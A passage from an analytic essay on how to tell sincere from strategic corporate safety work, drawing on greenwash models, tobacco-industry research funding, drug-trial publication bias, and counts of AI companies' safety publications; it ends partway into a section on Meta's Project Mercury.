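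The reward may come from activists as well as from lawmakers. According to Baron, an activist's power over a firm comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause. Egorov and Harstad (2017) model how activists, firms and regulators interact over time. Without an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and this private pressure helps activists and hurts firms. With an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to preempt public rules, and firms benefit while activists lose. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in their model but also leads to delay. The same voluntary measure can therefore be a concession in one setting and a way to buy time in another, even if the company's beliefs stay the same.

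### Telling part of the truth

A company with bad news can publish only part of what it knows. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define the term as disclosing good news about environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad. One of their examples, from a 2003 list of the worst offenders, is the cruise line Royal Caribbean. It pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of progress, but only 3 of its 26 ships had the equipment.

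In their model, a firm has two activities, each of which turns out to be an environmental success or failure. The manager may or may not know which. He wants to maximize the firm's market value, and he can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. If he reports a success without a full account, an activist investigates. If the activist proves that the manager knew of a failure and left it out, the firm pays a penalty.

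A manager who knows of one success and one failure can report both, report only the success, or say nothing. His choice depends on what investors already expect. A firm with a poor reputation reports both, because investors expected the failure but not the success. A firm with an excellent reputation says nothing, because it would gain little by announcing a success that investors had already assumed, and admitting the failure would hurt it. Firms with reputations in between greenwash by reporting only the success.

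The model is precise enough to give numbers. Suppose the manager has an even chance of learning each result, and the expected penalty is a fifth of the most that greenwash could possibly earn. By the formulas of Lyon and Maxwell, he reports both results if investors put each activity's chance of success below 20%. He reports only the success if they put it between about 33% and 89%, and nothing at all if they put it above about 95%. (In the gaps he varies his choice at random.)

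Every firm in this model is purely strategic, yet some are completely open and others are silent, so firms can differ in openness without differing in conviction. The firm with the worst reputation is the most open about a mixed record, and an outsider who judged sincerity by that openness would rank it as the most sincere.

Raising the penalty always reduces greenwash in the model, but it doesn't always produce more information. Suppose the expected penalty rises until it equals the greatest possible gain. A firm whose expected success rate is 50% switches from reporting only its success to reporting both results. A firm at 80% also stops greenwashing, but it reports nothing. Lyon and Maxwell say such firms "clam up". They note that activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg attacked BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, while Exxon attracted less attention despite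 being one of the loudest climate change sceptics. A company that saw this might well decide to advertise less.

Lyon and Maxwell cite evidence that fits the idea that companies disclose more under scrutiny. After the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Exxon had little choice, but the other companies had not spilled the oil, so greater scrutiny of the whole industry is a plausible explanation. The disaster may also have persuaded managers at those companies that the danger was more serious than they had thought.

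### How much safety profit alone would buy

Safety can also be profitable without pressure from activists or lawmakers, if accidents are expensive for the company that has them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety this incentive would produce in an AI supply chain. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, which in Tsoy's example are travel agencies with customer chatbots. A chatbot might harm its agency's reputation by giving someone unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. All of them maximise profit, so in the terms of the toy model, s is zero for every company.

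Each agency adds data until the next batch costs as much as it saves. This is more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. If five agencies sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, then by Tsoy's formula each agency aims for about 50% more data than the industry would choose collectively.

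However, more competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces each firm's sales and profits, which makes a saving on accidents worth less. In the model, adding competitors lowers the amount of safety data that each firm wants.

The provider may also invest too little, because its safety training benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that value in fees. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, the agencies pay by subscription, and 100 of the provider's training examples are worth 10 of an agency's own. If the agencies still add some data themselves, the provider will use about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more data, but each negotiates its fee separately.

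A legal minimum standard never lowers the total investment in safety in this model, although a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents raise investment but reduce profits. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the agencies for the risk it takes on. These results assume perfect enforcement, which no regulator has.

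Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, which greatly limits what the model can show about AI safety as a whole. In the model, firms invest nothing in safety if accidents cost them nothing. A catastrophe could hurt many people who are not customers and cost far more than any company could pay, so much of the harm would never appear in the company's accounts.

Still, the model provides a useful baseline for judging motives. Customers will pay for a chatbot that is less toxic or less likely to give bad legal advice, so a provider's work on these problems, however good it is, is weak evidence that the provider cares about safety for its own sake.

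### Where the models are too simple

The toy model treats a company's motive as fixed, but rewards may weaken it, as van de Ven and Graafland warned. Suppose a government introduces a prize for visible safety work, which raises R from 10 to 12. If managers start to see safety work as a way to win prizes, s might fall from 1 to 0.5. At a cost of 6, the company continues the warehouse inspections, which total 12.8, but stops replacing the valves, which now total 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. The prize has ended the more valuable project, and the public is unlikely to notice.

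A second difficulty is that companies rarely have a single decision-maker. Suppose the depot's safety engineer is sincere and can approve anything that costs less than 7, while a purely strategic executive decides on everything above that. The engineer replaces the valves when they cost 6, and the executive refuses when they cost 10. A fully sincere company would have done the same. But the executive also cancels the warehouse inspections when they cost 10, which a sincere company would not do. A researcher who knew only about the valves would have thought the executive was sincere too. It helps to know who could approve what, and changes in cost that move a decision from one person to another are particularly informative.

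The models also differ in how much companies know. In the toy model, the company knows how much harm each project prevents. A sincere company that put the harm from the corroded valves at 3 instead of 8 would leave them in place, and its mistake would look like indifference. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a manager may not know his firm's results. When he is likely to know them, investors treat his silence as a sign of bad news. If the chance of his knowing each result were 90% instead of 50%, the firm that went silent under the high penalty would report both its success and its failure.

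But a firm in their model has no reason to invest in better information, because doing so takes away the excuse of ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell think this is broadly consistent with research by Delmas, who found that many American firms chose not to adopt ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, because they wanted to limit public access to information about their performance. (Such systems can also help a firm to control its operations and comply with the law, benefits that the model leaves out.)

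The same reasoning applies to the depot. Suppose nobody has checked the valves, and a survey costing 1 has an even chance of finding them corroded. To the sincere company, replacing bad valves is worth 9 and costs 6, so the survey has an expected value of 1.5. That is more than it costs, so the company orders it. The strategic company wouldn't replace the valves even if it knew they were corroded, so the survey is worth nothing to it, and a written record of the corrosion could seriously damage it in court after an accident. It skips the survey, and can later say truthfully that it knew of no problem at the depot.

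## Which questions get studied and how the studies are designed

The strategic company skips the survey of its valves because it would not act on the results. If real companies behave this way, their motives should affect which questions they pay researchers to study. This is hard to check because companies with different motives usually also differ in their products, staff and equipment. The ideal comparison would keep the same funder and vary only who chooses the projects. The American tobacco industry unintentionally created something close to this comparison.

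### One funder, two ways of choosing

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, two years after the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. Its stated mission was to sponsor "quality, objective research in indoor air issues". A board of scientists reviewed some proposals, while others went to tobacco executives on the centre's board of directors, who could approve them without consulting the scientists. Barnes and Bero compared the two groups of projects in *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996).

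Bero later reported in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that between 1989 and 1993, CIAR spent $11.2 million on projects the scientists chose and $4.0 million, about a quarter of the total, on projects the executives chose. Of the scientists' projects, 70% dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the executives' projects dealt with second-hand smoke, at least twice the share among the scientists' projects.

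The executives' projects were also more likely to support the industry's position, and the industry was more likely to use them to argue against limits on smoking in public places. Data from two of these projects appeared at hearings on a federal workplace rule, and data from a third at a congressional hearing on banning smoking in aircraft. Six CIAR-funded researchers testified at government hearings, and in every statement they submitted, they agreed with the industry that second-hand smoke was not harmful.

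Tobacco executives supported research on secondhand smoke, the hazard they feared most. But most of their projects measured how much smoke people breathed in, and few looked at what it did to their health. Bero suggests that the industry wanted figures to back its claim that non-smokers inhale too little smoke to be hurt. The number of studies a company runs on a hazard is therefore a poor guide to whether it wants to know about the harm.

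The scientists' projects may also have helped the industry. Bero thinks they improved its credibility and drew attention to other pollutants. This could have happened even if the scientists chose every project on its merits.

CIAR was not a randomised experiment. The executives may have kept a separate track for work they already knew they wanted, so the two groups of projects may have started from different pools of proposals. This matters less than usual in a study of motive, because the aim is to measure what the executives wanted.

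Tobacco industry documents also provide evidence about motive from before the projects began, which most research on companies lacks. In 1978 a polling firm advised the industry's lobby group that its best long-run answer to the passive smoking issue was "developing and widely publicizing clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that non-smokers were safe. Notes of a meeting in London in February 1988 record a Philip Morris proposal for teams of scientists in many countries "to keep the controversy alive". Philip Morris helped to found CIAR the same year. Lawsuits made these documents public, and no one knows how typical the tobacco companies were.

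### The 16 Cities Study

In 1991, the lobby group's executive committee considered a plan for research to use against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. The planners had chosen one proposed project's finding before anyone had taken measurements. The project would "develop data demonstrating" that smoke in the typical workplace was too thin to pose a significant risk.

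Richard Barnes (not the Barnes who compared CIAR's projects), Hammond and Glantz used about 500 documents to trace the study's history in *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* (2006). In 1992, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds proposed to CIAR a national survey of smoke exposure. CIAR approached Roger Jenkins, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who had a proposal ready on February 16, 1993. CIAR's board approved $1.2 million three days later, without review by its scientists. R.J. Reynolds staff designed the study, ran the fieldwork and analysed the samples.

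The ambitious plan called for measuring the exposure of 100 non-smokers in each of 12 cities, and CIAR later added four more. Each person wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the day, and kept an hourly diary of cigarettes smoked nearby. Jenkins and his co-authors concluded that people were exposed to two to four times as much smoke in homes with smokers as in workplaces that allowed smoking. The industry cited this result to argue against smoking bans.

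Barnes and colleagues used the same measurements and reached the opposite conclusion. Much of the difference comes from the definition of a "smoking workplace". Jenkins included workplaces that confined smoking to certain areas, and even some where the participant saw nobody smoke all day. Workplaces with restrictions made up more than half of the category. Their median airborne nicotine level was 0.088 micrograms per cubic metre, against 0.575 in workplaces without restrictions, so including them made exposure to smoke at work look much lower than it was.

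Jenkins had also compared exposure at home with exposure at work, but OSHA needed to know how much a smoky workplace adds to a person's total exposure. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, a smoky workplace doubled total exposure for people who lived with smokers and raised it more than tenfold for people from smoke-free homes.

The industry's result didn't require falsified numbers, and an inspector who checked every pump would have found nothing wrong. MacDonald's point about the canoe paddle is partly right here. The data were still useful after the funder's purpose became known, but only because critics could sort them again.

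Jenkins's own sincerity is harder to judge. Early on, he complained to CIAR that too few participants were exposed to any smoke at work, and he asked for the extra cities. He later co-wrote papers from the same data showing that smoking restrictions reduce exposure. However, his original paper left out the cigarette counts from the diaries and gave the impression that Oak Ridge had controlled the design.

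Jenkins (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, accused his critics of choosing evidence to fit a preconceived notion. They had reported that one judge barred him from relying on the study in a lawsuit, but left out that a judge in Indiana overruled a similar objection less than six months later. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in a reply with the same title, wrote that he had not disputed their central findings. The critics were not neutral either, since Hammond and Glantz had both assisted OSHA in its hearings. But their case rests mostly on published figures that anyone can regroup, so it doesn't depend much on trusting them.

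### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

A funder can get the results it wants without changing the design of any study, by backing honest researchers whose methods already suit it. In 2017, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used a computer model to describe this bias, called industrial selection.

The historical example in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias. Some researchers believed that suppressing arrhythmias would help prevent heart attacks, and others doubted it. In the paper's account, none of these researchers did anything unethical, but drug companies funded the ones who were more likely to give them something to sell. Thousands of patients had died by the time the drugs' dangers came to light.

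In an invented example, ten laboratories test a heart drug that shortens lives. Seven count deaths and find against the drug. The other three measure only the heartbeat and find in its favour. If each laboratory runs ten experiments a year, 30% of the results favour the drug. The manufacturer then funds the three laboratories so that each can run fifty experiments a year. Now 150 of 220 results, or 68%, favour the drug, although no laboratory has changed its methods or misreported anything.

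Holman and Bruner's model adds scientists who learn from one another. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better and updates her opinion based on her own results and those of colleagues she is in touch with. Her methods also raise or lower her success rate by a random amount, and the spread of these amounts represents how much methods differ across the field. A company funds the scientists whose methods make its product look good enough, which lets them produce more results. The more methods vary, the less likely the scientists are to settle on the better treatment.

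This result is awkward for the many philosophers of science who regard a variety of methods as a protection against bias, because a company can pick researchers for their methods only if those methods differ.

Public funding can increase the bias if a government agency rewards productive scientists, because it will favour those whom the company has already made productive. Holman and Bruner found that the agency could counteract the company by ignoring industry-funded work when it judges productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that this requires the agency to know who funded which research, and that disclosures are often poor.

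They also object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model can tell in advance how often each scientist will produce a result it likes, which no real funder can do. In their own model, the company starts without this knowledge and learns by trial and error over 400 rounds. It keeps a score for each of 100 scientists. When a scientist it has funded reports a result it likes, her score rises and the company becomes more likely to fund her again. Half of its choices are random, because otherwise it would commit too early to someone who had just been lucky.

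The average scientist in this model gets a result that favours the truth 55% of the time. Even so, the company moves the whole field to the false conclusion when methods vary enough. When the only funder picks scientists at random, most of them reach the right answer. When the company and the random funder both operate, methods must vary more for the company to mislead the field. The authors suggest that agencies consider awarding some grants by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

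The tobacco companies seem to have done some searching of this kind. Bero quotes a 1978 memo in which a tobacco company's general counsel described special projects "designed to find scientists and medical doctors" who could serve as industry witnesses. Jenkins's laboratory had also worked with CIAR before the 16 Cities Study, so CIAR had some idea of what to expect from it. But not everyone the industry paid was honest, since a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in a CIAR-funded study of ventilation.

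The simulations show that selection alone could bias a field, but not how much of the bias in any real field comes from it. Real scientists often know who paid for a study and argue about its methods, whereas the simulated ones take every result at face value. Reviews of drug research have found that industry-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, even though their methods score at least as well on standard checks. Industrial selection would explain this, but so would comparing the product with a weak drug or not publishing failed trials.

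The mechanism also works if the company is sincere. Executives who believed that suppressing arrhythmias saved lives would have funded the same three laboratories, thinking they were backing the best science. But they might have been more likely to also pay for a trial that counted deaths, because they would have wanted to know the answer and expected it to be good. Executives who cared only about sales would have seen such a trial mostly as a risk of losing a product.

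### Choosing whom to test

A company can also influence a study by choosing where to run it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who wants a treatment approved and an evaluator, such as a drug regulator, who wants to approve it only if it is worth the cost. The researcher knows something about the subjects before the experiment begins and can exploit this, for example by selective sampling, running the trial on people likely to respond well.

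Suppose a drug has an even chance of working for the patients at each of two hospitals, and the company can run a trial at only one. If the company tosses a coin to choose the hospital and the trial succeeds, the regulator should expect the drug to work for 75% of all patients, because it works at the tested hospital and has an even chance of working at the other.

Now suppose the company knows where the drug works and runs the trial there. The trial then succeeds three quarters of the time instead of half. A regulator who realises this should expect the drug to work for only 67% of patients after a success, and for none after a failure, since the company would have avoided a failure if it could.

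Who loses from this depends on the regulator's standard. A regulator who requires 70% would have approved the drug after a success at a random hospital but rejects it after a success at a chosen one. The company never gets an approval and patients never get a good drug, so both sides would be better off if the company could not choose the hospital. A regulator who requires only 20% gains, because it would have approved the drug even after a failure at a random hospital, where the expected figure is 25%, but refuses it after a failure at a chosen one.

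Di Tillio and colleagues similarly find, in a more general model, that selective sampling hurts demanding evaluators and can help lenient ones. A purely strategic company may therefore ask for strict rules on how it picks its subjects, because without them a demanding regulator won't believe its good results. So a company's support for such rules is weak evidence of conviction.

A company and local utilities ran 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme across the United States, covering more than 8 million people. The first trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, and the effect was smaller at later sites, so even with this many people it is difficult to estimate the programme's effect on the average household. A company that wanted only to save as much energy as possible might well have started in the same places, so selective sampling doesn't require an intention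 to mislead.

Researchers may also interfere with who gets the treatment once the subjects are in the trial. Some have held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which group the next patient would join. In one comparison, trials that hid the group assignments poorly reported effects about 40% larger than properly randomised ones.

Di Tillio and colleagues trace random assignment to disputes between rivals who did not trust each other. In the 17th century, for example, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged doctors who believed in bloodletting to a contest for 300 florins. They would divide several hundred sick people by casting lots, then count the funerals on each side. Both sides wanted to win, and the lots would have kept either from taking the healthier patients.

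### What AI companies publish

No AI company has released internal files like the tobacco industry's, so researchers mostly have to count papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

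Safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% at the universities. But the companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, namely testing and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. They paid less attention to what happens once people use the product. Of all the companies' generative AI papers, 4% dealt with a set of high-stakes subjects that includes medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at the universities.

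That gap is small, but the total hides differences between subjects. Converting Strauss and colleagues' counts for each subject into rates adjusts for the universities' larger number of papers.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
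| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

The companies published about twice as often as the universities on factual and coding errors, and about a third as often on misinformation. This is roughly what we would expect if the companies cared only about profit. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a court case or writes broken code, and they may switch to a competitor. When someone uses a chatbot to mislead other people, most of the harm falls on people who are not the company's customers.

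The numbers are too small to support much more than that. The companies' rate for persuasion, flattery and addiction comes from six papers. Strauss and colleagues also found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which picked up many that are not about safety. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones counted as safety research, so a paper on using a language model to pick shares could appear in the table as work on a high-stakes risk.

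Comparative advantage could explain part of the pattern. Universities have medical schools and political scientists, while companies have the largest models and the engineers who train them. A company that cared only about preventing harm might reasonably study alignment and leave hospital trials to universities.

Access to data is a less convincing excuse for the companies. They hold the records of how people use their products, and outside researchers generally can't get them. If data decided what people study, companies would publish more than universities on products in use. Strauss and colleagues think the companies avoid the subject partly because their logs could reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, and lead to lawsuits. (They may also do this research and keep it to themselves, which a count of published papers would miss.)

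The companies' preference for studying models before release could also come from conviction. Strauss and colleagues attribute it partly to what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that a future AI system might cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Someone who believes this would want to study a model before anyone could use it, and would regard a chatbot's bad financial advice as a lesser problem. A strategic company might favor the same research because nobody can sue it over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Since both motives lead to the same topics, the motive can't be inferred from the topics.

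A comparison like the one at CIAR would be more informative. AI companies that give grants to outside researchers could release the full list of proposals and say whether scientists or executives made each decision. If the executives favoured questions with convenient answers, that would be better evidence than any count of papers by company.

### Safetywashing

Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety work when it does little for safety. The charge is plausible because alignment research often improves the product. A chatbot that follows instructions is less likely to do something harmful by mistake and is also much easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent.

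Profitable work can also prevent harm, so profit alone doesn't make it safetywashing. Replacing a faulty brake is safety work even if the mechanic charges for it. The profit only makes the work weak evidence that the company is motivated by safety. To show safetywashing, a critic has to show that the work prevents little harm.

A company's choice of test can make gains in general ability look like progress in safety. If it measures safety by counting a model's wrong answers to 1,000 medical questions, a more capable model will do better even without any safety research, so the company could report progress in safety every time it released a stronger model. A fairer test would compare models of similar general ability, or measure something that greater ability doesn't improve, such as whether the model flatters users who are wrong.

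Safety researchers now usually run tests on the model alone. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. These metrics are cheap and easy to repeat, and they can measure something important. But a field can improve its scores on them without learning whether people are safer, even when no one is trying to deceive.

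### Subjects that nearly everyone neglects

Silva also found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Part of this gap comes from Silva's definitions, which made papers about harm to people more likely to count as ethics papers. Silva defined ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and safety papers as research on aligning or securing highly capable systems. The growth figures are more informative because they show safety research overtaking ethics research across the field, at conferences where both universities and companies publish.

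Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for discussion of two harms, addiction to AI systems and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI. They searched the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found that developers gave these harms much less attention than hate speech, violent content, factual errors or weapons. Of some 18,000 papers at the leading technical conferences in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

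Whether a company studies chatbot addiction ought to help show which of the two motives it has. A company earns more if people find its chatbot hard to put down, so research that led it to discourage heavy use could cost it money. A strategic company should therefore avoid the subject, while a sincere one should sometimes study it. Companies hardly studied addiction at these conferences, but university researchers hardly did either, even though they lose nothing when people use chatbots less. The companies could have neglected it for the same reasons.

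Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. Companies must comply with laws, such as those on discrimination, and have commercial reasons to keep users comfortable. Violent text is also easier to identify than a slow loss of skill. Researchers under pressure to publish tend to prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and a study of deskilling might have to follow people for months. The last explanation is that universities now follow industry's research agenda because industry has the money and computing power and hires away academic talent.

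If the capture explanation is right, universities are a poor comparison group, because the companies' motives would also affect what universities study. But the explanation is difficult to test by counting papers, because a critic can blame the companies' self-interest when only universities study a subject and capture when nobody does. A better test would compare university groups that depend on company money or computing power with similar groups that don't, to see whether the independent ones study addiction and deskilling more often.

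## Which results get published

A company's motives should be easier to see in its decision whether to release a finished study than in its choice of topics, because it already knows what the research found. Drug trials offer the best evidence, since companies that want a drug approved must show the regulator results they may never publish.

### The same two drugs with different sponsors

Industry-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor's drug, but this may be because companies pay for trials of drugs that really are better, or test them against weak rivals. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, finds that drug companies do both, so she compares trials that tested the same two drugs but had different sponsors. The true difference between two drugs does not depend on who pays for the trial, so if the reported difference does, the sponsor's interest is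 the likely reason.

The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

The method also works for trials against a placebo. In trials involving the maker of paroxetine, another antidepressant, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points.

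Three trials of Effexor are too few to prove much, so Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 arms (groups of patients given a particular drug or a placebo). All were randomised and double-blind, so neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew which treatment each patient was getting. She counted a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer paid for the trial or had ties to one of the authors.

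When its maker was involved in a trial, a drug did 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) better against the same rival and was 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective drug in the trial. The 0.17 difference is about half the 0.35 by which the average arm beat the placebo, or the weakest drug in trials without one. Such a difference is called a sponsorship effect, the gap in reported results between studies paid for by an interested party and comparable studies that were not.

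| Published trials included | Sponsorship effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.17 |
| Drug pairs that only companies tested | 0.25 |
| Drug pairs with at least one trial free of industry sponsorship | 0.16 |
| All, giving larger trials more weight | 0.10 |
| Antipsychotics only | 0.09 |
| Published up to 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |

The effect is largest where companies compete. We would expect this if money is responsible, because competing sponsors each have a reason to favour a different drug. The effect is also larger for drugs that doctors went on to prescribe more often, although good published results may have led doctors to prescribe them. The figure for antipsychotics is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

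Companies also tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and a drug may have been approved partly because of a lucky early result. Adjusting for the time since approval lowers the effect only to 0.14, so this kind of luck cannot explain most of the effect.

### Missing trials

Sponsors could get better results by running their trials differently or by publishing only some of them. Oostrom looked at each trial's dose, length and number of patients, as well as the patients' age, sex, dropout rate and severity of illness. Sponsors did not seem to choose conditions that suited their drugs. Her best estimate is that these features explain 4% of the effect, but the true share could be as high as 45%. She had no data on some aspects of design, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

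Selective publication seems to matter more. For sponsored arms, an extra standard deviation of effectiveness made publication about 15 percentage points more likely. For other arms, the increase was 3 points, which could be chance. Editors' lack of interest in null results cannot fully explain this difference, because journals published weak results fairly often when no manufacturer had a stake in the drug.

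Nobody knows how many trials are missing, so Oostrom gives a range for how much of the sponsorship effect publication bias explains. Adding each of the 77 unpublished trials in her data once reduces the effect by 20%. But her sample contained results for only 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, which suggests that about four trials took place for every one she could see. Publication bias explains about half of the effect if each unpublished trial in her data represents four, and about 90% if every trial in the sample does. Both figures assume that the trials she couldn't see resemble the unpublished ones she could.

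In 2005, leading medical journals began to require preregistration, which means publicly recording a trial's plan in advance. Outsiders can then see that a trial was planned and ask what happened to it, though preregistration does not force a company to publish. The sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones. It was close to zero in the preregistered trials, though these made up only 12% of the sample. Preregistration may not explain the whole drop, because standards of openness were changing generally and a 2007 US law required companies to report results.

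Oostrom's study measures financial interest and how well drugs appear to work, but not side effects or what anyone at Wyeth believed. Managers who were convinced that Effexor was the better drug might have shelved a disappointing trial because they assumed it was flawed, then published a good one without asking whether it was flawed too. Cynical managers could have produced the same published record. Still, the decline after 2005 suggests that sincerity was not the main influence on what got published, since drug executives' sincerity probably did not change enough to explain it.

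### What the regulator had on file

Oostrom had to estimate the number of missing trials, but the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues could count them. A company that wants a drug approved in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008, Turner's team compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the trials published in medical journals.

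The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals (Ioannidis 2008, *Effectiveness of antidepressants*). *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the data, reports that 23 trials were unpublished. So 22 of the 36 trials that were not clearly positive never appeared. Most of the other 14 appeared in a form that made the drug look better than it had to the FDA, so almost all the published trials looked like successes.

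All 12 drugs looked less effective in the FDA's data than in the journals, by between 10% and 41%. The share of trials that went unpublished ranged from none for Prozac to 67% for bupropion. Every manufacturer had money at stake, so financial interest alone does not explain the variation. Differences in conviction might explain it, but there were only about six trials per drug, and a company whose trials all went well had no bad results to withhold.

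Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative trials in line with the FDA's conclusions. That is 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published articles still exaggerated how well the drugs worked, but half as much as the articles on the older drugs had.

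In the update's list of trials, journals reported negative results accurately more often when the trial was registered. They accurately reported six of the eight negative trials with a number in a public registry, but only one of the seven without. All five negative trials of vilazodone were unregistered, and none appeared in a journal. The makers of vortioxetine registered all four of its negative trials and published them. They may have been more honest, but registration also made it harder for them to hide a failure.

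### Side effects

Unreported side effects are closer to a safety programme's concerns than exaggerated benefits are. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 evaluations of how researchers report harm. A median of 46% of published accounts gave any information on adverse events, compared with 95% of unpublished accounts of the same studies. Anyone who relied only on the published accounts would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events.

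A journal article is much shorter than a report to a regulator, so lack of space must explain part of this gap. Unlike Oostrom's comparison, the review does not isolate the effect of the sponsor's interest, so it shows that journal articles often omit harms but not why they do.

There is better evidence of motive for Study 329, in which SmithKline Beecham tested paroxetine on depressed teenagers in the 1990s. The drug failed to beat a placebo on the main measures. Kondro and Sibbald reported in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2004 that the company had advised staff in a 1998 document to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit the commercial damage. The 2001 journal article on the trial described paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated. Le Noury and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the original data in *Restoring Study 329* and found no benefit,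 and more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among the teenagers on paroxetine than among those on the placebo. The 1998 document is unusually useful because it records a commercial aim three years before the article it helps to explain.

### Tobacco's private experiments

The tobacco industry paid for public research on second-hand smoke through the Center for Indoor Air Research, but Philip Morris also studied it privately at its laboratory in Cologne. In the 1980s, the laboratory tested sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of second-hand smoke. Schick and Glantz found the results in the industry's internal documents and reported them in *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke* (2005). Gram for gram, inhaled sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic to animals as the smoke that smokers draw in. Philip Morris did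 not publish these experiments, and the industry continued to dispute that second-hand smoke was harmful.

Here, too, there is evidence of motive from before the research. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth?* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) reports that around 1970 the company's head of research recommended buying the laboratory, partly because the company could do work there that it was reluctant to do in the United States.

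Philip Morris, unlike the company that skipped the survey of its valves, apparently had a use for the answer, perhaps in designing cigarettes or preparing for lawsuits. So a company's private research on a hazard is not good evidence that it intends to act on it for the public's benefit.

### Meta's Project Mercury

Horwitz (2025), in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, reported for Reuters on filings in a lawsuit that school districts had brought against Meta and other social media companies. In 2020, in a project called Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened to people who stopped using Facebook. (The first version of the story also mentioned Instagram, but Reuters corrected this.)

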